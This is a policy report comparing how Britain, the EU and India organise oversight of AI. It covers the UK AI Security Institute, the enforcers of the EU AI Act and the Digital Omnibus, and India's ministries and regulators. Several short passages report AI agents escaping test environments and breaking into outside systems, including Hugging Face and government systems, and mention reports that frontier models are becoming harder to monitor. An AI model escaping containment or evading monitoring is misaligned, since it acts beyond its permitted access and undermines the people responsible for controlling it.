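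The Institute has always depended on companies for access to their models. In 2023 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised the British government early or priority access for safety research. The following year the Commons science committee was worried by suggestions that some developers had not let the Institute test their models before release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out that the Institute still has no statutory power and that developers deal with it voluntarily. A company breaks no law by refusing a test or by releasing a model after a bad result.

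The Institute is a civilian body with close ties to the intelligence services. The director of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, sat on the advisory board of the original taskforce. The Institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and ministers stressed that connection when they renamed the Institute. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that the Institute shares information on models with its foreign counterparts, especially on national security. Britain has therefore avoided, at least in public, the American quarrel over whether intelligence agencies or civilians should do the testing.

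The Institute's links to the prime minister are even closer. Henry de Zoete, one of its two directors, advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street. The reorganisation moved the Institute into the Cabinet Office in July 2026. It also created an AI Taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI at the centre of government.

On November 29, 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* about AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. The next day, Burnham read from the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors thought that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they were "highly uncertain". They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant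 limitations" and that there is no reliable proof the methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

At the same hearing, Burnham presented four principles for controlling AI and said they had come partly from the Institute. Few regulators that can fine companies have as much influence over a prime minister. The letter was only part of what changed his mind, however. He had promised in September to put AI at the centre of Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the weekend before the hearing.

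The Institute's influence comes mainly from knowledge that ministers need and cannot easily get elsewhere. Its staff have tested models from several competing companies, so they can make comparisons that no single developer can. Companies have some reason to cooperate, since the Institute cannot fine them and a good relationship with the British government is useful. Foreign governments also want its expertise. Britain chairs an international network of bodies that measure and evaluate advanced AI, whose members include the United States, France and the EU. Burnham has offered the Institute's help to other countries and asked it to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

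These arrangements could end quickly. Without Parliament's consent, a prime minister less interested in AI could move the Institute again, cut its budget or stop it publishing, much as American officials told CAISI to do in June. The companies could also share less with the Institute. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Most of the leading developers are American, and the June order gives the US government thirty days with a covered model. British testers have no such arrangement, and an American export restriction could end their access even if the developer wanted to continue it.

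A statute would protect the Institute from some of this. It would also change the relationship with companies that the Institute has relied on so far, since they might volunteer less to a tester that could use the results against them. Parliament could limit that risk by giving a separate regulator the power to compel companies and leaving testing to the Institute. But the regulator would depend on the Institute's findings, and companies, knowing this, might still volunteer less.

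### Were the regulators ready?

The white paper's approach works only if regulators can apply its principles. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, concluded in July 2023 that large parts of the British economy were unregulated or only partly regulated. Its examples included recruitment, where no regulator has a comprehensive view of how employers treat applicants, so there was nobody to apply the white paper's principles.

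The Commons science committee found in 2024 that regulators' success would depend on their powers, coordination and resources. The government had offered £10 million to improve regulators' skills, which the committee called clearly insufficient. The committee welcomed a government promise to check whether regulators needed new powers. It also asked ministers to report to Parliament every quarter on whether their own criteria for legislating had been met, according to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*.

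By February 2026 the regulators' resources varied widely. Ofcom told the human rights committee that it had about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, though the transcript leaves unclear whether the 60 are part of the 100. It thought this was enough to meet the challenge. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, had a budget of £17.1 million, the same as in 2012. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, described that as a 35% cut over ten years, during which the commission had taken on extra work.

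Stephenson gave an example of what can go wrong when regulators are slow. The tax authority used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63% of those cases the person had not left permanently. Some had come home through Ireland, across a land border where nobody records arrivals.

In Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*, the regulators say they lack resources more than powers. Stephenson certainly held that view. But the regulators were mostly talking about harms that already fell within their fields. The committee looked at what happens before a product reaches those fields. It concluded in September that regulators cannot test an AI system before its release or stop one that poses an unacceptable risk, a problem that more staff would not solve.

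The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, surveyed public bodies for its 2024 report on AI in government, and 70% of those that responded said a shortage of skills was a barrier to using AI. This is weak evidence about regulators, because the survey asked about public bodies' own use of AI, but regulators have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists.

The government has mostly responded by defending its existing approach. In September it told the Lords that existing regulators would continue to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Its formal reply to the human rights committee, on November 20, again emphasised specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The reply was due on November 14. Campaigners still complained in a letter of December 1, the Open Rights Group's *Joint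 letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), that no reply had appeared.

### International principles before a bill

The Labour party won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The new government repeated the idea in its first legislative programme, but no bill followed. In October 2025, according to a UK Parliament transcript, a witness told MPs and peers that even the consultation had reportedly slipped into the new year. The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with existing systems such as ChatGPT, because the government had described its subject as "tomorrow’s models, not today’s".

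On September 14, 2026, the human rights committee called for a much wider law. Its bill would put heavier obligations on riskier systems, ban some uses and require prior approval for others. Both developers and the businesses that use their products would have to carry out checks. A single independent regulator, set up by statute, would write codes of practice and punish breaches. The report made 20 recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, so its proposals go well beyond frontier models.

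Narayan, the minister, said at the Labour party conference that autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material may face a lawsuit from the owners, but that does not amount to a ban. Narayan's argument also largely leaves out models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain. In a letter to Byrne of September 23, Narayan (2026) was more cautious, and said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions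 under consideration".

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee added to the pressure on November 18 with *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British oversight of advanced AI. These include the lack of any legal right of access to models, duty to report incidents or power to stop a dangerous system. Unlike the human rights committee, the business committee concentrated on the developers of frontier models. It cited recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and entered government systems.

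Burnham answered on November 30, at the hearing where he read out the Institute's letter. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Ministers on a Cabinet committee can settle disputes between departments, and their decisions bind the whole government. The committee could therefore repair some of the division caused by his July reorganisation. It gives ministers no new power over companies, and the independent regulators do not take its orders on individual cases.

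His four principles were that people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, that developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and that AI should serve the public good. He suggested that the experts might work inside the companies. The principles resemble several of the business committee's proposals, as Byrne remarked, but Burnham wants other governments to accept them before Britain writes them into law. He hopes G20 leaders will agree to a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027.

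There is a reasonable case for that order. Few frontier developers are British, and a company facing strict rules in one medium-sized market could release its model elsewhere first, whereas common rules would be harder to avoid. But agreement depends heavily on the United States. Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, hours before Burnham asked the same meeting for a single set of global principles, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Britain was also hesitant that month and had not signed a declaration led by Finland that called for AI to remain under human control, according to Wingate (2026) in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

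Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit. He told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The government's immediate response is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It lets ministers add requirements later, but Burnham acknowledged that it would not deal fully with the wider problems of AI and gave no date for a bill that would.

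## Who enforces the EU's AI Act?

Unlike Britain, the EU has a general law on AI. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates. It bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring, policing and medical devices, and lighter ones on chatbots and AI-generated images. Separate rules cover general-purpose models.

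Who enforces a rule in the Act depends partly on whether the rule covers a model, which is a trained program that can do many tasks, or a system, which is a product built with a model. It also depends on whether the rule applies to a provider, who puts a system on the market, or a deployer, who uses it at work. The field matters too, because banks, police forces and medical devices have their own supervisors.

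### One law and its enforcers

The table includes the changes made by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Article | Who is responsible | For what |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | EU AI Office, for the European Commission | General-purpose models |
| 75(1) | EU AI Office | Most systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines |
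| 70 and 74 | National market surveillance authorities | Other AI systems |
| 74(3) | Usually the existing product regulator | High-risk AI in products such as medical devices |
| 74(6) | Usually the financial supervisor | High-risk AI that banks and insurers use in their services |
| 74(8) | Data protection authority, or a body that is equally independent | High-risk AI for police, borders, courts and elections |
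| 74(9) | European Data Protection Supervisor | AI that EU institutions use |
| 77 | Equality bodies, ombudsmen and other guardians of fundamental rights | No enforcement under the Act, but a right to documents |

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on models, so no national authority can fine a developer for breaking them. Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission's AI Office demand documents, evaluate a model and order the developer to correct a problem, and Article 101 lets it impose fines, according to 高's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

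Even so, the Commission was slow to decide which body would examine the newest models. Before these powers applied, a spokesman named three that might get access to OpenAI's models, according to The Decoder: the AI Office, the Commission department that houses it, and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to ENISA, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

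The Act borrows the idea of a market surveillance authority from product law, under which such bodies already check toys and machinery. Each member state must appoint at least one and choose one as the single point of contact for the Commission and other countries. It must also appoint a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the independent bodies that test some high-risk products before sale. Data protection authorities have a role in overseeing AI used in policing and border control, which makes it harder for an interior ministry to supervise its own police. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions and can fine them, as the European Commission explains.

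Fundamental-rights bodies have a more limited role. For example, an equality commission that suspects that a hiring tool discriminates can obtain the documents that the Act requires the company to keep. Since the Omnibus, it has to request them from the market surveillance authority, which gets them from the company if necessary. The commission keeps any power it has under other laws to question the company directly.

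### A hospital tool with three supervisors

Suppose a hospital in Helsinki uses software that reads patients' records and recommends drug doses. A small Finnish company built the software on a model from a large American developer.

The AI Office supervises the model. The Finnish Medicines Agency, one of the existing regulators that Finland appointed under the Act, supervises the tool, which counts as a medical device because it recommends treatment. The Finnish data protection ombudsman supervises the use of patients' records under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which the AI Act leaves in force. If the software company operates in several countries, one country's data protection authority may take the lead.

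An independent testing body would normally examine a tool like this before it goes on sale. Under the Omnibus, a single procedure can cover both the medical device rules and the AI Act's requirements. But the AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices do not apply until August 2028. Until then, the medicines agency relies mainly on the device rules.

Which authority supervises depends on the company and the product. If the American developer sold the dosing tool itself, the medicines agency would still supervise the tool. The AI Office would normally supervise a system made by the same company as its model, but the Omnibus makes an exception for regulated products. If the developer sold the hospital an assistant that only typed up meetings, the AI Office would supervise the developer and a Finnish authority would supervise the hospital's use of it. An early dispute could therefore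 be about whether a product is a medical device.

No single authority settles every disagreement among the three. If the medicines agency finds that the tool recommends dangerous doses and suspects a fault in the model, it can restrict the tool but cannot investigate whether the developer complied with the rules on models. If the developer withholds information that the agency needs, Article 75(3) lets the agency ask the AI Office to obtain it. The Office then has thirty days to supply whatever it judges relevant.

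The ombudsman could separately find that the hospital had no right to feed the records into the tool. The hospital would then have to stop doing so, even if the medicines agency thought the tool was safe, because approval under one law does not excuse a breach of the other. The AI Board, where member states' representatives meet, could discuss the case but not decide it. If Finland took the tool off its market and another country's authority objected, the Commission would decide whether Finland's action was justified. National courts could hear challenges to either Finnish authority's decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final ruling on what the laws mean.

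The three authorities examine the same hospital tool, but they duplicate little of each other's work because they examine it for different reasons. Each might notice something that the others have no duty to look for. Enforcement is weakest when a fault could lie in either the model or the tool. A dosing error could come from how the developer trained the model, how the small company designed the tool or how the hospital uses it, and no authority can pursue all three under the AI Act.

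### Late appointments

Member states had until August 2, 2025 to appoint their authorities. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). Some had announced nothing, and others had announced a choice but not put it into law.

A list kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, is the best guide to how many states met the deadline. By June 17, 2026, nine of the 27 had appointed both kinds of authority. At least three of the nine, Italy, Slovenia and Finland, did so through laws that took effect after the deadline, so at most six met it. Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline.

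By June, another twelve states had made partial progress, with a bill, an announcement or one of the two appointments. Six had appointed neither authority. In March, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight single points of contact on the Commission's list. More states have probably made appointments since June, because several parliaments were considering bills and Poland's lower house had passed one that month.

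The law firm CMS gives a much larger figure in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, which concluded from the Commission's first list that every state had complied. That is hard to reconcile with the other counts. The list may include many bodies that already checked products under older laws. If so, it shows how many regulators could take part in enforcement, but little about how many governments had made the decisions the Act requires.

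The Commission can start legal proceedings against a state that fails to appoint an authority. The delay also affects the fundamental-rights bodies, which all 27 states have named, because since the Omnibus these bodies have to request documents from the market surveillance authority. Austria has 19 such bodies on the Commission's list and Belgium has 20, but in June neither country had a market surveillance authority under the Act.

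Germany, Spain, Ireland and Italy show how differently governments have approached the job.

| Country | Who checks AI systems | Who approves the testing bodies | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy | The same agency | Bill awaiting votes in parliament |
| Spain | A specialist AI agency created in 2023, with sector regulators | A government directorate for AI | Agency at work, second appointment still in a draft law |
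| Ireland | Fifteen existing bodies | Two ministers and two regulators | Both in law |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Agency for Digital Italy | Both in law since October 2025 |

Germany plans to give both jobs to an agency with long experience of regulating large companies. Italy split them between two agencies, one of which specializes in computer security. Spain can gather AI specialists in one place, but they will need help from regulators who understand banks or hospitals. Ireland's fifteen bodies already know their fields, but each has to find AI expertise, and they all have to interpret the law in the same way. The Irish government planned a National AI Office, separate from the EU's, to coordinate them and become the country's point of contact by August 2026.

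These designs are largely untested because the duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. For now, national authorities mainly enforce the bans, which have applied since February 2025, and the newer rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI.

### What the Digital Omnibus moved

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, before the AI Act's high-risk rules had taken effect. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional deal in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law entered into force on July 27, and the AI Office's new powers applied from August 2.

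The original Act gave the AI Office power to supervise an AI system when the same company made both the system and its underlying model. The Omnibus makes this authority exclusive and extends it to systems built on a model from another company in the same corporate group. It also adds AI in the online platforms and search engines that the EU has designated as very large, which the Commission already supervises under another law. The AI Office, rather than up to 27 national authorities, would now supervise a chatbot that a frontier developer builds on its own model. A business that only uses the chatbot stays under national supervision.

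National authorities, rather than the AI Office, oversee some systems that fit this description: regulated products, systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, and some systems from police forces, border agencies and financial institutions.

If a national authority suspects that a system supervised by the Office breaks the Act, it can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it won't. Before the Office bans or recalls a system, it must notify the authorities in the countries affected. It can also inspect a company's premises, make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties until the company complies.

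Having one supervisor should spare companies 27 national interpretations of the same rule, but it sacrifices speed and local knowledge. A national authority may be the first to hear from people harmed by a chatbot, and under the new arrangement it might wait four months to learn whether anyone will investigate.

The Omnibus takes machinery out of most of the AI Act because the Act might have overlapped with the machinery law. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028. For other products, the Commission can switch off an AI Act requirement where the product's own law already gives at least equal protection.

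The Omnibus also delayed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028. Providers of AI tools that generate content got four more months, until December 2, 2026, to add machine-readable labels if their tools were already on sale. New bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or of people without their consent, took effect on the same day.

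Lawmakers said they delayed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems partly because some governments had missed the deadline for appointing the national authorities that would enforce them, and partly because technical standards were missing.

Regulated products were the hardest part of the negotiations. Parliament and the Council had expected a deal in late April, but disagreement over the list of product laws delayed it, according to Mondaq. The data protection authorities also had a direct interest, and the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, issued a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor on January 20, 2026.

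The final law protects the position of data protection authorities in some respects. The European Data Protection Supervisor still oversees EU institutions' AI systems, and data protection authorities must be involved in any supervised trial of AI that uses personal data. But the law also lets more organisations process sensitive information, such as people's health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The original permission covered only providers of high-risk systems. Providers of other AI, and organisations that use it, can now do the same if it is strictly necessary and they meet a list of conditions.

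### The AI Office's staff and record

Not all of the AI Office's staff work on enforcement, because the office also promotes AI research and business. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The difference may come from the date or the method of counting.

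The AI Office's safety unit and its regulation and compliance unit had 71 people in total when enforcement began, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if everyone in both units worked only on those models, the Office would be about 50 people short. The Omnibus also gave it more systems to supervise. Lawmakers asked the Commission to provide enough permanent staff, but the posts it has advertised are contract positions.

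The AI Office has struggled to recruit. In 2025 it still had no lead scientific adviser and no head of its safety unit, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as lead scientific adviser. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports its work.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over models on August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Virkkunen had said that developers would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models. These powers go well beyond those of the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, which depend on developers' cooperation.

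The first test came almost at once. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during security tests. Commission officials said that both companies had told them before making the incidents public, according to Euronext. But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, 高 reported. Even by the officials' account, the Commission did not discover the incidents itself.

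On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Developers of models that pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks or loss of control, had to answer extra questions. In Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer who represents model developers describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready.

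Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on September 11 that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission would not comment on which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

The Act may not cover a model that escapes during a company's internal tests. It applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, as the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows, and a model still in testing may not yet be on any market. Euronews raised this question in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and lawyers contested the Act's reach, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The case against applying the Act is weaker when the model is already on sale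 in Europe, because its developer then has continuing duties to assess and reduce the model's risks.

By October 9 the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office made the demand after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

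As far as the public record shows, the AI Office has so far only asked questions. That is not surprising after four months, since a fine based on thin evidence could fail in court. But in an open letter to EU leaders that month, Pour Demain and other groups urged the Commission to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computing power a developer has used.

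## Who is in charge of AI policy in India?

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) has the strongest claim to be in charge. Its minister chairs the group that coordinates AI policy, its most senior official chairs the group's panel of experts, and the India AI Safety Institute belongs to a programme that the ministry runs. But India, like Britain, has no general law on AI, and MeitY cannot give orders to the central bank, the securities regulator or another ministry. The government set up the coordinating group only in April 2026, after several of these bodies had made their own AI plans.

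### Ministries, regulators and advisers

| Body | Its part of AI safety | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| MeitY | Online platforms, personal data and general AI policy | Writes binding rules under the Information Technology Act of 2000 |
| Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), part of MeitY | Cyberattacks | Can demand information and give directions to companies |
| Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, part of the home ministry | Fraud and other crime that uses AI | Can notify platforms of unlawful content |
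| Reserve Bank of India, the central bank | AI in banks, lenders and payment companies | Licenses, directs and fines them |
| Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) | AI in brokers, funds and exchanges | Registers, fines and suspends them |
| Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) | AI in telecom networks | Regulates prices and service quality, but only advises on wider policy |
| Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade | Copyright, including the use of protected works to train models | Administers the Copyright Act, which only Parliament can amend |
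| Principal Scientific Adviser | Scientific advice to the government | None |
| NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank | National AI strategy | None |

MeitY's main tool is the part of the Information Technology Act that protects "intermediaries", such as social networks, from liability for what their users post. They keep that protection only if they take the care the ministry's rules require. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, explains that platforms must promptly remove deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and become liable if they fail in their duties. In January 2026, MeitY used the rules to send X a notice over its chatbot Grok, and in February it amended them to require labels on realistic AI-generated media.

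The protection fits chatbots badly because Parliament wrote the Act more than two decades ago for services that carry other people's content. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh et al., 2025) says that the protection probably does not cover many systems that generate or alter content themselves. A company that never had the protection cannot lose it, although a court might hold the company directly responsible for what its model produces. The paper recommends that Parliament amend the Act to define the duties of developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users.

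### The telecom regulator's proposal

In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate AI. On July 20 TRAI recommended one.

In 2019 the Department of Telecommunications asked the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) for advice on AI and big data in the telecom sector. TRAI concluded that the risks went well beyond telecoms and that rules for one sector would leave the others exposed. It proposed an independent statutory body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, which would define responsible AI and decide how the definition applied to particular uses. High-risk uses that directly affect people would be subject to legally binding duties. A second body, with members from several ministries, industry and universities, would advise the authority.

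The government never created the authority that TRAI proposed. TRAI could not require it to, because TRAI's policy recommendations do not bind the government under the law that established the regulator. The proposal conflicted with the government's stated policy. Rivalry between ministers is unlikely to explain the inaction, since Ashwini Vaishnaw was in charge of both telecoms and MeitY at the time.

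The authority could have made binding AI rules for every sector, which no Indian body can do now. This would not automatically have ended the overlap. Unless Parliament also decided whether the authority's rules outranked the central bank's, banks would have had one more regulator to satisfy.

### An advisory that lasted two weeks

The following year MeitY itself tried to control the release of AI models. In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot angered the government with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the answer broke Indian law. On March 1 the ministry sent platforms an advisory saying that anyone offering Indian users a model that was unreliable or still being tested needed the government's explicit permission first and had to label the output as possibly wrong. Platforms had fifteen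 days to report what they had done.

Start-ups and investors protested that this amounted to a licensing system. The ministry had not said how to apply for permission, who would judge a model or what counted as unreliable, a term that could apply to any language model because they all make mistakes. On March 4 Chandrasekhar said that the advisory applied to large platforms and not to start-ups, though the text did not make that distinction. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with a new one that dropped the permission and reporting requirements but kept the labelling requirement.

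MeitY issued the first advisory alone. No other agency blocked it, but the ministry withdrew it after criticism from the industry it also promotes. The advisory's legal basis was also weak, because the Information Technology Act lets the ministry set conditions for a platform's protection from liability but does not mention approving software before release. Lawyers could reasonably doubt that ignoring the advisory was an offence. Companies still had reason to take it seriously, since the ministry could argue in court that a platform that ignored it had not taken proper care.

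The 2025 guidelines advise regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they are necessary. Since March 2024, India has had nothing like the pre-release testing that the American and British governments arrange with developers.

### Banks, brokers and copyright

SEBI, one of two financial regulators that made their own AI plans in 2025, published a consultation paper in June on the use of AI in the securities markets. The paper proposed that firms make a senior manager with technical knowledge responsible for their models, test the models before and after putting them into use, and tell clients when AI affects the service they receive. Firms that used AI only for internal purposes would have lighter duties. SEBI had already changed its regulations that year to make firms responsible for the results of any AI they use, including tools bought from someone else.

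In August a committee of the Reserve Bank of India published a framework for AI in the financial sector with seven principles, which it called "sutras". It also recommended that the central bank tolerate a firm's first or one-off AI error if the firm had taken precautions. MeitY's committee cited this recommendation a few months later but added that the rule of law was paramount, which suggests that it was uneasy about extending the same tolerance to every industry.

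A financial group that owns both a bank and a broker could come under both the central bank and the securities regulator. Their proposals don't obviously conflict, and they are similar enough that one set of controls would probably satisfy most of both. Acting separately also had a benefit, because the central bank wrote seven principles for the financial sector that MeitY's committee then adapted for the whole economy.

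The industry department set up a committee in April 2025 to consider whether developers may train models on copyrighted works. Indian law allows some "fair dealing" with such works for private use and research, but MeitY's committee thought this exception probably did not cover much commercial training. In its November guidelines, it suggested that the industry department's committee consider an exception for text and data mining, which would let developers copy works to analyse them, while protecting copyright holders.

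The next month, the industry department's committee opposed such an exception in a working paper. It proposed a compulsory licence under which developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and copyright holders could not refuse but would receive royalties. The two committees had given the government different advice, but neither proposal was law, so no developer faced conflicting orders. However, a company deciding whether to set money aside for royalties could not reliably tell whether it would owe them.

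The industry department's committee had promised a second paper by February 2026 but still had not written it in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Later that month MeitY published its own handbook on sharing data for AI training, as Hindustan Times reported in *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). The handbook applies a system that India first used in finance, in which a digital token records a person's permission to share data. It addresses privacy but leaves the copyright question open. MeitY's committee had warned that the privacy technology might reduce a model's performance, and that the system could do little about harm from a model after training.

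### The case for coordinating without a law

In 2023 the government set up an advisory group on AI under the Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood. A subcommittee of that group drafted the guidelines. MeitY published the draft in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions. In July MeitY appointed a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, to produce the final version. Sood unveiled it on November 5, with MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, present, according to News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

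Ravindran and colleagues argued that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage because existing laws already covered many of the risks. Someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake can face charges under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. A developer who trains a model on personal data without consent comes under the data protection act of 2023. As in Britain, sector regulators would enforce these laws in their own fields. On this view, a general law would add procedures for small companies in a country that wants people to adopt AI quickly, and lawmakers would have to write it before they had much evidence of harm in India.

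The committee proposed collecting that evidence in a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report harm confidentially and without fear of penalties. Regulators could turn voluntary measures into requirements as the industry matured, and Parliament could pass new laws in the long term.

The committee's examples show the limits of relying on existing laws. The data protection act was not yet in force when the committee cited it. The government issued the necessary rules later that month and initially gave companies eighteen months to meet most of their duties. The committee also cited a law banning the use of scans to learn the sex of a foetus, which India passed to prevent sex-selective abortion. The committee wanted the government to check whether that law dealt adequately with AI models that analyse radiology images.

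Existing laws also mostly deal with uses of AI, and the committee wanted to continue that approach by having sector regulators govern applications, without regulating the underlying technology. It listed loss of control over AI among the main risks and recommended human oversight, audits and automatic cut-offs, especially in critical sectors. Although a bank regulator can impose those safeguards on a bank, no Indian regulator has clear power to impose them on the developer of a frontier model.

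### The group that MeitY set up

The committee asked for three institutions: a small, permanent AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries and regulators, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it, and a better-funded India AI Safety Institute. MeitY created the first two on April 13, 2026, but changed the Governance Group considerably. The table compares the committee's proposal with the membership in MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026).

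| | Proposal of November 2025 | Group of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Governance Group | AI Governance and Economic Group |
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | IT minister |
| Ministries and departments | IT, home affairs, external affairs, science, telecoms | IT, economic affairs, science, telecoms |
| Regulators | TRAI, the central bank, SEBI, the competition and data protection authorities, and others | None |
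| Advisers | NITI Aayog and the Principal Scientific Adviser's office | NITI Aayog, the Principal Scientific Adviser, the Chief Economic Adviser and the National Security Council's secretariat |

The committee had called its list of members illustrative, so MeitY was free to change it. The new name reflects a recommendation in the government's Economic Survey, which the group also carries out, according to Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*. The group's terms of reference now include planning the use of AI over the next decade, estimating which jobs it will affect, and sorting uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". This work is useful, but it gives a group of ten people a second large subject besides safety.

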